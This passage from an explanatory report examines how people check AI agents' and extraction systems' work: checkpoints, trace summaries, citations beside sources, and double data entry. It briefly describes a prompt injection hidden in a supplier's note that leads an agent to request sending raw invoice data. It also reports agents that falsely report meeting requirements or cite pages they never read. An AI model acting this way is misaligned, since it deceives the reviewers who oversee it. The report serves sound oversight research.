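This gives V(4) = 1.53. The same method gives V(3) = 2.39, V(2) = 3.22 and V(1) = 5.48. At the start of the task, the best plan is to check after step 2:

V(0) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (1 + 2 + V(0)) + 0.21 × (2 + 1 + 5.48)

Here 0.49 is the probability that both steps are correct, 0.30 the probability that step 1 is wrong, and 0.21 the probability that step 1 is right but step 2 is wrong. Solving the equation gives V(0) = 7.5. The complete plan is:

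| Steps confirmed so far | Check next after | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Step 2 | 7.5 |
| Step 1 | Step 3 | 5.5 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | Step 5 | 3.2 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | Step 5 | 2.4 |
| Steps 1 to 4 | Step 5 | 1.5 |

If nothing goes wrong, the person checks once after the two unreliable opening steps and again at the end. Checking after every step would take an expected 9.0 units, compared with 9.7 for checking only at the end.

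The best number of checkpoints depends on how reliable the agent is. In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, the best plan had a checkpoint after nearly every step when the agent got each step right 70 percent of the time or less. At 99 percent, the best plan had a single checkpoint at the end. Checking step by step therefore saves less time on short tasks as agents improve. Errors still accumulate in long tasks, and an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

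### Does checking earlier save time?

Zhou, Roy and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited an image and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end.

With the extra checkpoints, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.5 percent less time. People spent more time confirming, but less time looking for errors and waiting for the agent to redo work. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the extra checkpoints.

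The time saved depended on when the agent made its mistake. It was about 29 percent for early errors and 2 percent for errors in the middle. For late errors, the extra checkpoints made the task about 4.5 percent longer because they interrupted the person while everything was still correct.

All of the runs in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracy the researchers assumed for each step, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checkpoints would only add time to those runs. The average saving in practice would therefore be smaller than 13.5 percent.

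The model also assumes that one mistake spoils every later step. That is reasonable for an agent that picks the wrong travel dates and then books flights, a hotel and a taxi for them, but less so for the hospital's table, where swapped digits in one trial don't affect the other 19 and are as easy to correct at the end as at the start. However, if the AI made a mistake that affected every trial, such as taking interim figures whenever a report had both interim and final ones, a check after the first two or three reports could save a lot of rework.

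The model accounts only for time, so it does not distinguish between putting the wrong item in a shopping cart and permanently deleting a file. Companies often place checkpoints according to an action's consequences instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. It also warns that checking individual actions is already becoming hard to keep up, and that attackers may try to wear reviewers down with requests or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

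### The person at the checkpoint

The checkpoint model assumes that a person who confirms the work has judged it correctly, but in 5 of the 40 tasks observed in the same research, the person failed to identify an existing error. In three of these, people noticed that something was wrong but couldn't find the first faulty step, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

Under this model, a missed error does extra damage because confirming a state also marks every earlier step as correct. If the person later notices that the result is wrong, she starts looking after the last state she confirmed and never reaches the step that caused the problem.

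*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people wrongly approve what an agent proposes. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, and half the proposals broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice data into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. In many of the violations, as in this one, no single step reveals the problem.

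| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55% | 8% | 16 |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 13% | 39 |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences linked to the log | 24% | 14% | 33 |

Reviewers who saw more of the history caught more bad requests but also refused slightly more good ones. Overall, they got better at telling the two apart, with d′ rising from about 1.3 to 1.8. The difference between the full log and the linked summary was small enough to be due to chance.

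In the five-step example, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one of the first two steps is wrong. If the person at the first checkpoint missed 24 percent of such errors, the best of these rates, about one run in eight would still continue from a faulty state that she had confirmed as correct.

Other evidence suggests that the miss rate may be higher than 24 percent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve an agent's actions as it worked allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40 percent. Checkpoints can save time and prevent harm only to the extent that people use them to catch errors.

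### Checking an agent's work on the web

The most serious evidence against relying on steps comes from three Microsoft Research studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The studies examined Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays a trace of its plans, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had experience with AI agents.

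In the first study, participants used the agent for three tasks and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer.

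The trace could also mislead people. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and several looked into them only when the final answer seemed suspicious. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 software developers, who similarly described their oversight as spot-checking and quick judgement rather than full review.

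The second study tested three summaries meant to make the traces easier to review. Participants received a finished answer with one of the summaries and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The first summary was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. The second was a short text whose claims linked to screenshots, much like citations. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. With all three, participants could also view screenshots and the full trace.

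| Summary | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 390 |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 |

When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One participant wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. The flowchart showed the process most prominently and had the worst result on wrong answers.

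These percentages come from only 23 judgements of wrong answers per summary, so 39 percent is 9 judgements and 65 percent is 15. Each summary had its own set of questions, and some sets may have been harder. The participants' explanations are stronger evidence than the ranking, because they show how people persuaded themselves to accept wrong answers. The list of requirements also took longest to use, and participants consulted the full trace more often with it than with the other summaries.

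For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace and linked each entry to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the original one. When they correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48 (73 to 77 percent).

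Even this small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers rather than from catching more errors. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one. Their average confidence when they missed an error also rose, from 3.6 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one on a seven-point scale.

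The green check marks beside the requirements may be partly to blame. The researchers filled in the list by hand, but they followed the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface still displayed a check mark. Participants could also redo the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

### Why steps helped in arithmetic and misled on the web

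A person can check an arithmetic step using little more than the step itself. If a solution gives the area of a floor 5 feet wide and 10 feet long as 50 square feet, a student can catch a wrong calculation by repeating the multiplication, and a wrong measurement by looking at the problem on the same screen.

A step in a web task usually describes something that happened elsewhere. "Found the ticket prices on the aquarium's website" is a sensible step, but it doesn't show whether the agent read the right price, guessed one or overlooked a discount for local residents. The reviewer can easily end up judging whether the plan was good instead of whether the agent carried it out correctly. In the observations behind the checkpoint model, the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the agent's plan and its execution. In one travel task, the list of actions had the agent selecting July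 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

The students also had to name the faulty step, which forced them to consider the steps one by one. The Microsoft participants only had to decide whether the answer was correct, so they could stop once the process seemed reasonable. None of these studies varied only the kind of step or only the instructions, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

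Hiding the steps would not solve the problem, because participants in the second Microsoft study struggled to understand the requirements and citations without knowing how the agent had reached its answer. Some also used the process to find errors. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, which the question required.

A step needs to give the checker something to compare. In the hospital's case, "took the sample size from the results table on page 6" would look equally reasonable for all 20 trials, including the one with the swapped digits. A useful step would show the 221 on the page next to the 212 in the cell. To expose the interim figure, it would also have to record which analysis the AI chose and what other analyses the report contained. Taking this information from the document and a log of the AI's actions would be safer than relying on the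 AI's own description, which may contain the same errors as the table.

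## The case for showing each claim beside its source

Supporters of this approach want every claim in an AI output to appear beside its evidence, so that a checker can compare the two without searching for the source. Someone who sees 212 in a cell and 221 in the trial report next to it can spot the discrepancy. The theory behind this approach comes from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023). Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer, and that for this purpose it hardly matters whether the explanation accurately describes the AI's reasoning.

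### Explanations that let a person verify

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points have the same colour. Finding a solution can take extremely long, but checking one is quick.

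Most of the explanations that researchers have tested don't let the reader verify the AI's answer. For example, an AI that judges whether a review is positive might highlight the words that influenced it most. The reader learns something about the AI from this, but not whether its judgement is right. Highlighting can allow verification when the question is factual and the AI highlights the answer in a trusted source, because the reader can then check the answer from that passage alone.

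Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental comparisons by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five comparisons where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

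More capable models don't seem to provide this kind of explanation by default. Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of questions and found that larger size and further training made answers much more accurate, but didn't make the justifications any better at helping raters tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Four ways to point to a source

An AI system can point to its evidence more or less strictly. Each method rules out some errors and leaves others.

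| Artifact | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a document | A non-existent source, if a program tests the link | A document that doesn't support the claim |
| Page reference | Very little until someone reads the page | A page that doesn't contain the value |
| Quotation matched by a program | Invented quotations | A real passage that supports only part of the claim, or none of it |
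| Value inserted by symbolic reference | Copying errors between the data and the text | The wrong value from the data, wrong words around it, errors in the data |

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses AI systems cite are made up, so links are worth testing.

A model can cite a page number, which looks more precise than a link, without having found anything on that page. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers took data that people had extracted from ten documents, made 40 cells wrong by swapping entries between columns and between documents, and asked a model to review the result. The model approved all 40 and gave page numbers for them. It also approved three of four random pieces of text they had inserted, and cited pages as the source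 of two.

A program can reject a quotation that doesn't appear verbatim in the document, but a real quotation may still not justify the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested models that had to back up clinical claims with quotations. For most models, the quotations at least partly supported the vast majority of claims and rarely contradicted them, but full support was much less common. In one type of failure, the quotation supports only part of the claim, and the model adds the rest. For example, a model might claim that a drug reduced deaths without serious side effects, but quote a sentence that mentions only the reduction in deaths.

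The strictest method keeps the model from writing the values itself. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a system that writes text from data with named fields, such as the statistics of a basketball game. In place of the visiting team's city, the model writes the field name "visitor.city", and a program replaces it with "Portland". The reader can hover over a value to see which field it came from. The model can also write a calculation, such as the sum of two quarter scores, and leave the arithmetic to the program.

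The model could still choose the wrong field, but it rarely did. Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 games and judged more than 99.5 percent correct. A simpler program, which searched the data for each number in a finished text, linked fewer than half of the numbers to the right field. SymGen does not check the words around a value, so a sentence could correctly say that a player scored 30 points but wrongly call that a career best.

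The hospital could use symbolic references in its one-page summary, so that every number came directly from a cell in the table. This would prevent copying errors, but the table's wrong sample size of 212 would still appear in the summary. The trial reports have no named fields to reference, so the strictest available method for the table is to support each entry with a quotation that a program matches against the report.

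### The hospital's errors beside their sources

With invented wording for the trial reports, the hospital's four wrong cells might look like this:

| Cell | Highlighted passage | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|
| Patients: 212 | "We randomly assigned 221 patients." | The digits |
| Deaths, treated group: 31 | "In the treated group 19 patients died, and in the control group 31." | The group for each number |
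| Patients who responded: 64 | "At the interim analysis, 64 patients had responded." | The word "interim" |
| Patients with serious side effects: 18 | "Serious side effects occurred in 18% of patients." | The percent sign |

A program could catch the first error by checking whether the number in the cell appears in the passage. The other three would pass this test because the AI copied a real number from the report.

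To catch those three, a person needs the words around the number. If the system highlighted only "31" or "64", it would show a match and hide the mistake. The highlight should cover at least the whole sentence, or the row and column headings if the number comes from a table. The checker also has to read those words, and half of the code reviewers studied by Fregnan and colleagues missed a defect directly below the rule it broke.

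### How often citations support their claims

The first measurements of citations in AI search engines were discouraging. In Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human judges found that citations fully supported only 59 percent of Bing Chat's statements and 68 percent of NeevaAI's. Across all the engines tested, about three quarters of the citations supported the statement they accompanied.

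Later results vary widely. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Wu and colleagues, who found that 50 to 90 percent of responses from seven models contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, they found that about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, on medical questions. An automated judge found support for 47 percent of the 12,175 cited statements it could score. The judge was stricter than human coders, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated the share at 57 percent, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation.

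*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that three models made to real biomedical papers and trial records. The cited work supported the claim in 37 percent of cases and partly supported it in 47 percent. In the other 16 percent, the model had cited the wrong paper. This last figure was 11 percent with a second AI judge, so the result depends somewhat on the judge.

At the other end of the range, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy was 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with web search. The studies used different questions and models and treated partial support differently, so their figures can't show whether citations have improved since 2023. Even at 94 percent, 24 of the hospital's 400 citations would fail to support their cells. The checker would find six times as many bad citations as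 wrong values, and she would have to check whether the value beside each bad citation was also wrong.

How often a chatbot cites sources is not a good guide to its accuracy either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited a source in 98 percent of its responses and was right 85 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 85 percent and was right 94 percent of the time. Across the six chatbots compared, citation rate and accuracy had no statistically significant relationship, though six is too few to rule one out.

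One reason to show each claim beside its source may be that models don't necessarily take a statement from the source they cite for it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a 2026 study in which van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

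### How often people open the sources

A link to a source helps only if readers follow it, and few do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a cited source in 1 percent of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without an Overview. According to the Pew Research Center, the data came from 900 US adults who agreed to share their online activity in March 2025. People may search for different things when an Overview appears, but the difference in click rates remained after the researchers controlled for key features of the query.

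Chatbot users check references a little more. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22 percent and clicking on about 12 percent. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate.

Somebody looking up a film's release date has little reason to open the source, and a reviewer at the hospital would presumably open many more sources than that person would. But if she opened 12 percent of the passages at random, she would have only about a 40 percent chance of seeing the evidence that exposes at least one of the four errors. This is a good argument for displaying the passage beside the claim instead of behind a link.

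### Side by side or one after the other

Showing the passage beside the claim isn't always the best way to reveal a difference. In one experiment, people looked for a small difference between two otherwise identical abstract images. When the images were side by side or one above the other, people took about nine seconds to find it, and in 6 to 7 percent of trials they failed to do so within 30 seconds. When the images appeared one after the other in the same place with a brief gap, people failed in 2.4 percent of trials. Without the gap, they found the difference quickly and made no errors.

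A viewer comparing two images side by side has to hold part of one in working memory while she moves her eyes to the matching part of the other. When one image immediately replaces the other, the differences seem to jump or flicker, which draws her attention to them.

In *Visual Search for Change*, Rensink measured how much people can compare at once. Participants looked for the one rectangle in a group that kept changing its orientation or contrast. The time they needed grew in proportion to the number of rectangles, and they could monitor the orientation of only about five at a time. *Detection of artifacts in clean and corrupted video pairs* notes that side-by-side videos force viewers to move their eyes between matching regions, while switching between the videos in one place emphasises small differences. It also notes that relatively little research has examined how the display affects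 what people detect.

Switching works only if the two versions line up exactly, and a table cell doesn't line up with a sentence in a trial report. The hospital could extract the number from the report and display it in the same place and typeface as the cell, but a program that can do that can also compare the digits itself. For errors that need a human reader, the experiments suggest putting the passage close to the cell and having the reviewer compare one value at a time. She can easily remember one three-digit number while she moves her eyes, but not a row of 20 values.

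None of these experiments involved text, and studies that vary only the display while people check transcriptions or labels seem rare. The closest is a trial of a tool for medical reviewers, described in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*. The tool shows a trial report beside the data form, and the person filling in the form can pin each entry to its place in the report. A second person then verifies the entries.

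Twenty-six pairs of reviewers took part, and the final results came out in 2019. The error rate was 17 percent with the tool and 16 percent with ordinary verification. The confidence interval for the odds of an error ran from 1 percent lower with the tool to 17 percent higher, so any reduction in errors was probably very small. The tool also added about 20 minutes per article. An early conference abstract by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues was titled *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time*, but the tool saved time only in comparison with two people each extracting all the data.

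People extracted the data in this trial and presumably spent some of the extra time placing pins, which an AI could do for them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing the source will make the final table more accurate.

### Do passages and highlights help people catch errors?

The best evidence in favour comes from *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which tests a browser extension that answers questions about web pages and highlights its evidence on the page, including on maps and images. Ninety-two students judged answers and completed web tasks, half of which were wrong, with the highlights on or off. With the highlights on, their hit rate rose from 60 to 70 percent and their false alarm rate fell by half.

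*HoT* (2025) tested a different kind of highlighting, called "highlighted chain of thought", in which a model repeats the question, marks the key facts in it and marks the same facts in its answer. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions. As before, half of the answers were wrong. Students who saw highlights worked faster but missed more errors.

| Material | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Seconds |
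|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, no highlights | 60% | 29% | 0.8 | 73 |
| Web pages, highlights | 70% | 14% | 1.6 | 67 |
| Worked answers, no highlights | 72% | 21% | 1.4 | 62 |
| Worked answers, highlights | 55% | 16% | 1.1 | 47 |

The d′ values are approximate because they come from average rates. They suggest that highlights made students much better at judging the web answers, but more trusting of the worked answers and slightly worse at judging them.

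The most likely reason is that PageGuide's highlights led students to the original page, where they could see whether the evidence was there, while the highlights in *HoT* were in the model's own text. A model can mark all the right facts and still reason wrongly from them. This fits Fok and Weld's distinction between explanations that let people verify an answer and those that only describe how the AI reached it.

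The web page comparison also set PageGuide against a weak baseline. Without highlights, 15 percent of the students reported that they couldn't confirm what the agent had done, and one complained of seeing only the output. Part of the gain may therefore come from having any evidence at all. Students judged correct answers 11 seconds faster with highlights, but took about as long to judge wrong answers with them as without them.

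*HoT* argues that highlights would still improve users' accuracy in practice because most AI answers are correct. That may be true, but the hospital wants to find four errors in 400 cells, and its reviewer could accept every cell and be 99 percent accurate without finding any of them.

Other experiments found smaller effects or none. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had 60 people check basketball summaries, some with a wrong number planted in them. People who could hover over each number to see its source were no more likely to find errors, but they took 20 percent less time and felt slightly more confident. In the second Microsoft study, people who had a text with citations still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

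When Irons and colleagues gave people three paragraphs instead of a full article, the hit rate rose slightly, but the false alarm rate also rose, to 16 percent. At that rate, a reviewer would mark about 63 of the hospital's 396 correct cells as wrong. She might be less suspicious of a table with so few errors, but she would probably also catch fewer of them.

Showing the source often saves time, but the tool for medical reviewers made ordinary verification slower, and PageGuide's highlights didn't help students reject wrong answers any faster. The effect on the hit rate depends on what people could see before and on whether the highlighted text can settle the question.

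### Real passages that mislead

A passage can be genuine and still mislead. The report does give 64 as the number of patients who had responded at the interim analysis, but if the final figure is four pages later, a checker who sees only the highlighted sentence has to notice "interim", realise why it matters and look for the final figure. This is harder with longer outputs. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues found that the kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over those with three paragraphs could have been due to chance.

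The source can also be wrong. Fok and Weld limit their claim about highlighted text to trusted sources, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues assume that the data is trustworthy. If a trial report misprints its own sample size, the cell will match the passage and the checker will approve the wrong number.

The system also chooses which evidence the checker sees and which it omits. Irons and colleagues included the AI's answer in the search that found their three paragraphs, so even a wrong answer brought up the text most similar to it. This did little harm in their experiment because the wrong answers were invented, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, and people could see that the paragraphs didn't support them. But a search for the interim figure would find a sentence that contains it.

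The hospital could reduce this risk by searching for the column's definition, such as "patients who responded, final analysis", without including the AI's answer. The checker would then see any competing figures along with the one in the cell. Irons and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations could argue both for and against an answer. They cite earlier experiments in which such explanations reduced, but didn't eliminate, people's tendency to accept wrong answers.

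## The case for doing the work twice and comparing

Even with a passage beside each of the hospital's 400 values, a checker has to look at all of them and notice the four that are wrong. Data managers have long used double data entry, or double-keying, to give her a much shorter list. Two people or systems fill in the same table independently, a program compares the versions, and she looks only at the cells where they differ.

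### From punched cards to digitised books

Double-keying is older than the computer. In offices that used punched cards, an operator typed figures from a paper form into a machine that recorded them as holes in a card. A second operator put the finished card into a similar machine, the verifier, and typed the same form again. The verifier compared each keystroke with the hole in the card and stopped when they didn't match, so the operator could recheck the form and retype the figure. After several failed attempts, it cut a notch in the card to mark the column for correction.

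Clinical trials later did the same with software. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, define double entry as two people independently typing the data from a form and a third person resolving the differences. The last step, in which a person decides which of two conflicting versions is right, is called adjudication. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines in which the two typists worked in separate databases so that neither depended on what the other had entered.

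Libraries and archives use double-keying for old books. The Women Writers Project's *Encoding Guide for Early Printed Books* describes it as probably the most accurate way to capture a text, with as few as one wrong character in 20 pages.

Resolving disagreements between two outputs is easier than proofreading one. Suppose a second system also fills in the hospital's table and also gets four cells wrong, but different ones. The program lists the eight cells where the two tables differ, and the original table is wrong in four of them. The error rate in the cells the reviewer checks has risen from 1 percent to 50 percent, so she no longer has to stay alert through hundreds of correct values. She also knows that at least one of the two numbers for each cell is wrong.

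### Typing twice and looking twice

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, compared double entry with the more common habit of checking one's own typing by eye. They randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to one of three methods and had each student copy 30 data sheets into a computer. One group typed everything once, another typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper (visual checking), and the third typed it twice and corrected the mismatches (double entry). Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing once.

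An earlier conference presentation of the same design, with 215 students, gives times and error counts. Each student entered 1,260 values.

| Method | Average minutes | Average errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 31 | 11.6 |
| Visual checking | 37 | 10.2 |
| Double entry | 48 | 0.4 |

If the three groups typed equally well, visual checking removed about 12 percent of the errors and double entry removed about 97 percent. The 12 percent is far below the hit rates in the proofreading and spreadsheet experiments, perhaps partly because fewer than one value in 100 was wrong and the students were checking their own work.

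The worksheet for double entry also flagged values outside the allowed range, so the comparison wasn't responsible for all of the benefit. But range checks alone would have missed a lot. Thirteen of the 215 students made especially serious errors, such as entering whole questionnaires in the wrong order, and only five of them typed many impossible values. None of the 13 had used double entry. When the researchers treated each student's data as a separate small study, errors by two of these students turned a strong difference between men and women into a strong difference in the opposite direction.

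### Reading aloud

Reading aloud is a cheaper alternative, in which one person reads out the typed data while another follows along on the original form. *A comparison of error detection rates between the reading aloud method* (Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues, 2003) tested it on 560 forms from a Japanese registry of kidney transplants. The forms had 104,720 fields, and the first typists had made errors in 0.34 percent of them. The study also varied whether the person who had typed a form helped check it.

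| Method | Hit rate, different operator | Hit rate, same operator |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 88% | 69% |
| Reading aloud | 60% | 40% |

Double entry took 75 hours in total, and reading aloud took 58. The difference between the columns matters as much as the difference between the methods. Someone who types a form twice will often misread the same handwriting both times, so the entries match and the program doesn't flag the error.

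The evidence on reading aloud is inconsistent. In *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (2011), visual checking left 25 times as many errors as double entry and 10 times as many as reading aloud. Reading aloud therefore left about two and a half times as many errors as double entry, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a larger experiment, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*) planted errors in the entries for 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method. Reading aloud without a partner was faster than double entry and often more accurate than reading aloud with one.

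### Agreement is not correctness

The same experiment exposed a weakness in adjudication. Whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two versions match each other but not the data sheet. Some introduced new errors this way. Barchard and colleagues suggest bringing in a new person to correct the mismatches and directing attention to the original sheets.

An adjudicator at the hospital could make the same mistake. If she sees only "212" and "221", she has to guess, and either choice will clear the conflict from her list. She also needs to see the passage from the trial report, so double-keying works best with the source display from the previous section.

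Some published error rates measure whether the two entries agree rather than whether they are correct. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that the two entries at one site differed in 23,099 of about 1.5 million values. It gives the final error rate, after a supervisor had settled the differences, as 0 percent. That rate counts only the remaining disagreements, so it leaves out values that both typists got wrong in the same way.

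A German project measured how many errors remain after double-keying. In *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying* (2013), Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken had 22 people proofread 7,208 double-keyed pages from 170 historical books against images of the originals. The proofreaders found 830 transcription errors, or 91 per million characters. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because proofreaders miss errors too.

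In many of the surviving errors, the typists confused letters that look alike in old German type: "u" with "n", "b" with "h", and "f" with the long "s". Pages from 1780 to 1799 had more than ten times as many errors per character as pages from 1840 to 1859, perhaps because the older prints are in worse condition and their typefaces more ornate. Sometimes a typist silently corrected a misprint in the original, for example by typing "des" where the book has "drs". Both typists work from the same unclear page and may expect the same word, so they can make the same mistake independently.

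### Typing a value and finding it

The hospital's AI has to find each value in a trial report before recording it, but most double-entry experiments test only the recording. Garza and colleagues pooled error rates from clinical research published between 1978 and 2008.

| Method | Pooled error rate |
|---|---|
| Finding values in medical records | 6.57% |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% |
| Single entry from a form | 0.29% |
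| Double entry from a form | 0.14% |

Very few of the studies compared methods directly, so the halving of errors from single to double entry is weak evidence of what double entry achieves. The difference was much larger between finding a value and copying it. People who had to find a value in a patient's record made more than 20 times as many errors as people who copied it from a form.

Systematic reviews, which collect and combine all the trials on a question, pose the same difficulty. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimate that one person extracting data for a review gets about 30 percent of items at least slightly wrong, regardless of experience. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* reports a randomised trial of whether a second person helps. The 100 participants extracted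 figures on side effects from published trials and then cross-checked them. Errors became less common, but the rate was still high, and the researchers suggest considering a third extraction.

Finding a value requires interpretation, and two careful people can interpret an ambiguous report in the same wrong way. Double-keying would therefore work less well for the hospital's table than it did in the experiments on typing.

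### Is it worth the cost?

Critics of double entry mostly accept that it reduces errors but doubt that the reduction justifies typing everything twice. Pronker, Geerts and colleagues (2011), in *Improving the quality of drug research or simply increasing its cost*, analysed three early-stage drug trials and found double entry an inefficient use of time and money. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* covers four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, in which double entry reduced wrong entries but had little effect on the estimates of infection or on how the researchers rated the drug.

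The two sides even disagree about what one study showed. In *Single vs. Double Data Entry in CAST*, Reynolds-Haertle and McBride (1992) found that double entry lowered the error rate in a heart-drug trial from 0.17 to 0.05 percent. It took 37 percent more time, which they considered worthwhile. In *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues (2008) cite the same study as evidence that double entry did not significantly reduce errors.

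Critics have proposed checks that take less work. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) recommends a continuous sampling plan, a method from factory inspection. In its classic form, an inspector checks every record until she has seen a set number in a row without errors, then checks only a fraction of them, and returns to checking everything when she finds an error. This keeps the average error rate below a chosen limit, but she would miss most of the hospital's four errors because she would skip most of the cells.

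Automatic range checks take even less work. Mauri and colleagues used a program to flag unlikely values in a survey of 6,446 people, such as a height below 140 centimetres. Of the 416 ages it flagged, 11 were real errors, while a check of 800 randomly chosen records found one wrong age. But all four of the hospital's wrong values are plausible, so a range check would find none of them.

Cost is a weaker objection when an AI does the second entry. Vivekanantha and colleagues had GPT-5.2 extract 384 values for less than two dollars. An error in the hospital's table also does more harm than one in a trial database, because it misstates the result of a whole trial rather than a value for one patient. The main burden is then the adjudicator's time, and the main doubt is whether two AI systems make different mistakes.

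### How many errors pass unseen

A short calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose two systems fill in a table of n values and get shares p₁ and p₂ of them wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share p₁ × p₂. An error escapes the comparison only if both also give the same wrong value, which happens with probability c. The expected number of errors that pass unseen is:

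U = n · p₁ · p₂ · c

The expected number of conflicts for the adjudicator is:

A = n · (p₁ + p₂ − p₁ · p₂) − U

Suppose each system gets 1 percent of the hospital's 400 values wrong, and that when both are wrong about a value, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. Then U is 400 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.004, so the hospital could expect one error to pass unseen in every 250 such tables. A is about 8, so the adjudicator would look at about eight cells per table instead of 400.

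Now suppose that a fifth of each system's errors have a shared cause, such as a report that prints the interim figure in its abstract and the final one in an appendix. Each system still gets 1 percent of the values wrong, but both give the same wrong answer for 0.2 percent of them. Comparing the outputs would miss 400 × 0.002, or 0.8 errors, from these shared causes alone.

| Assumption | Conflicts to settle | Errors that pass unseen |
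|---|---|---|
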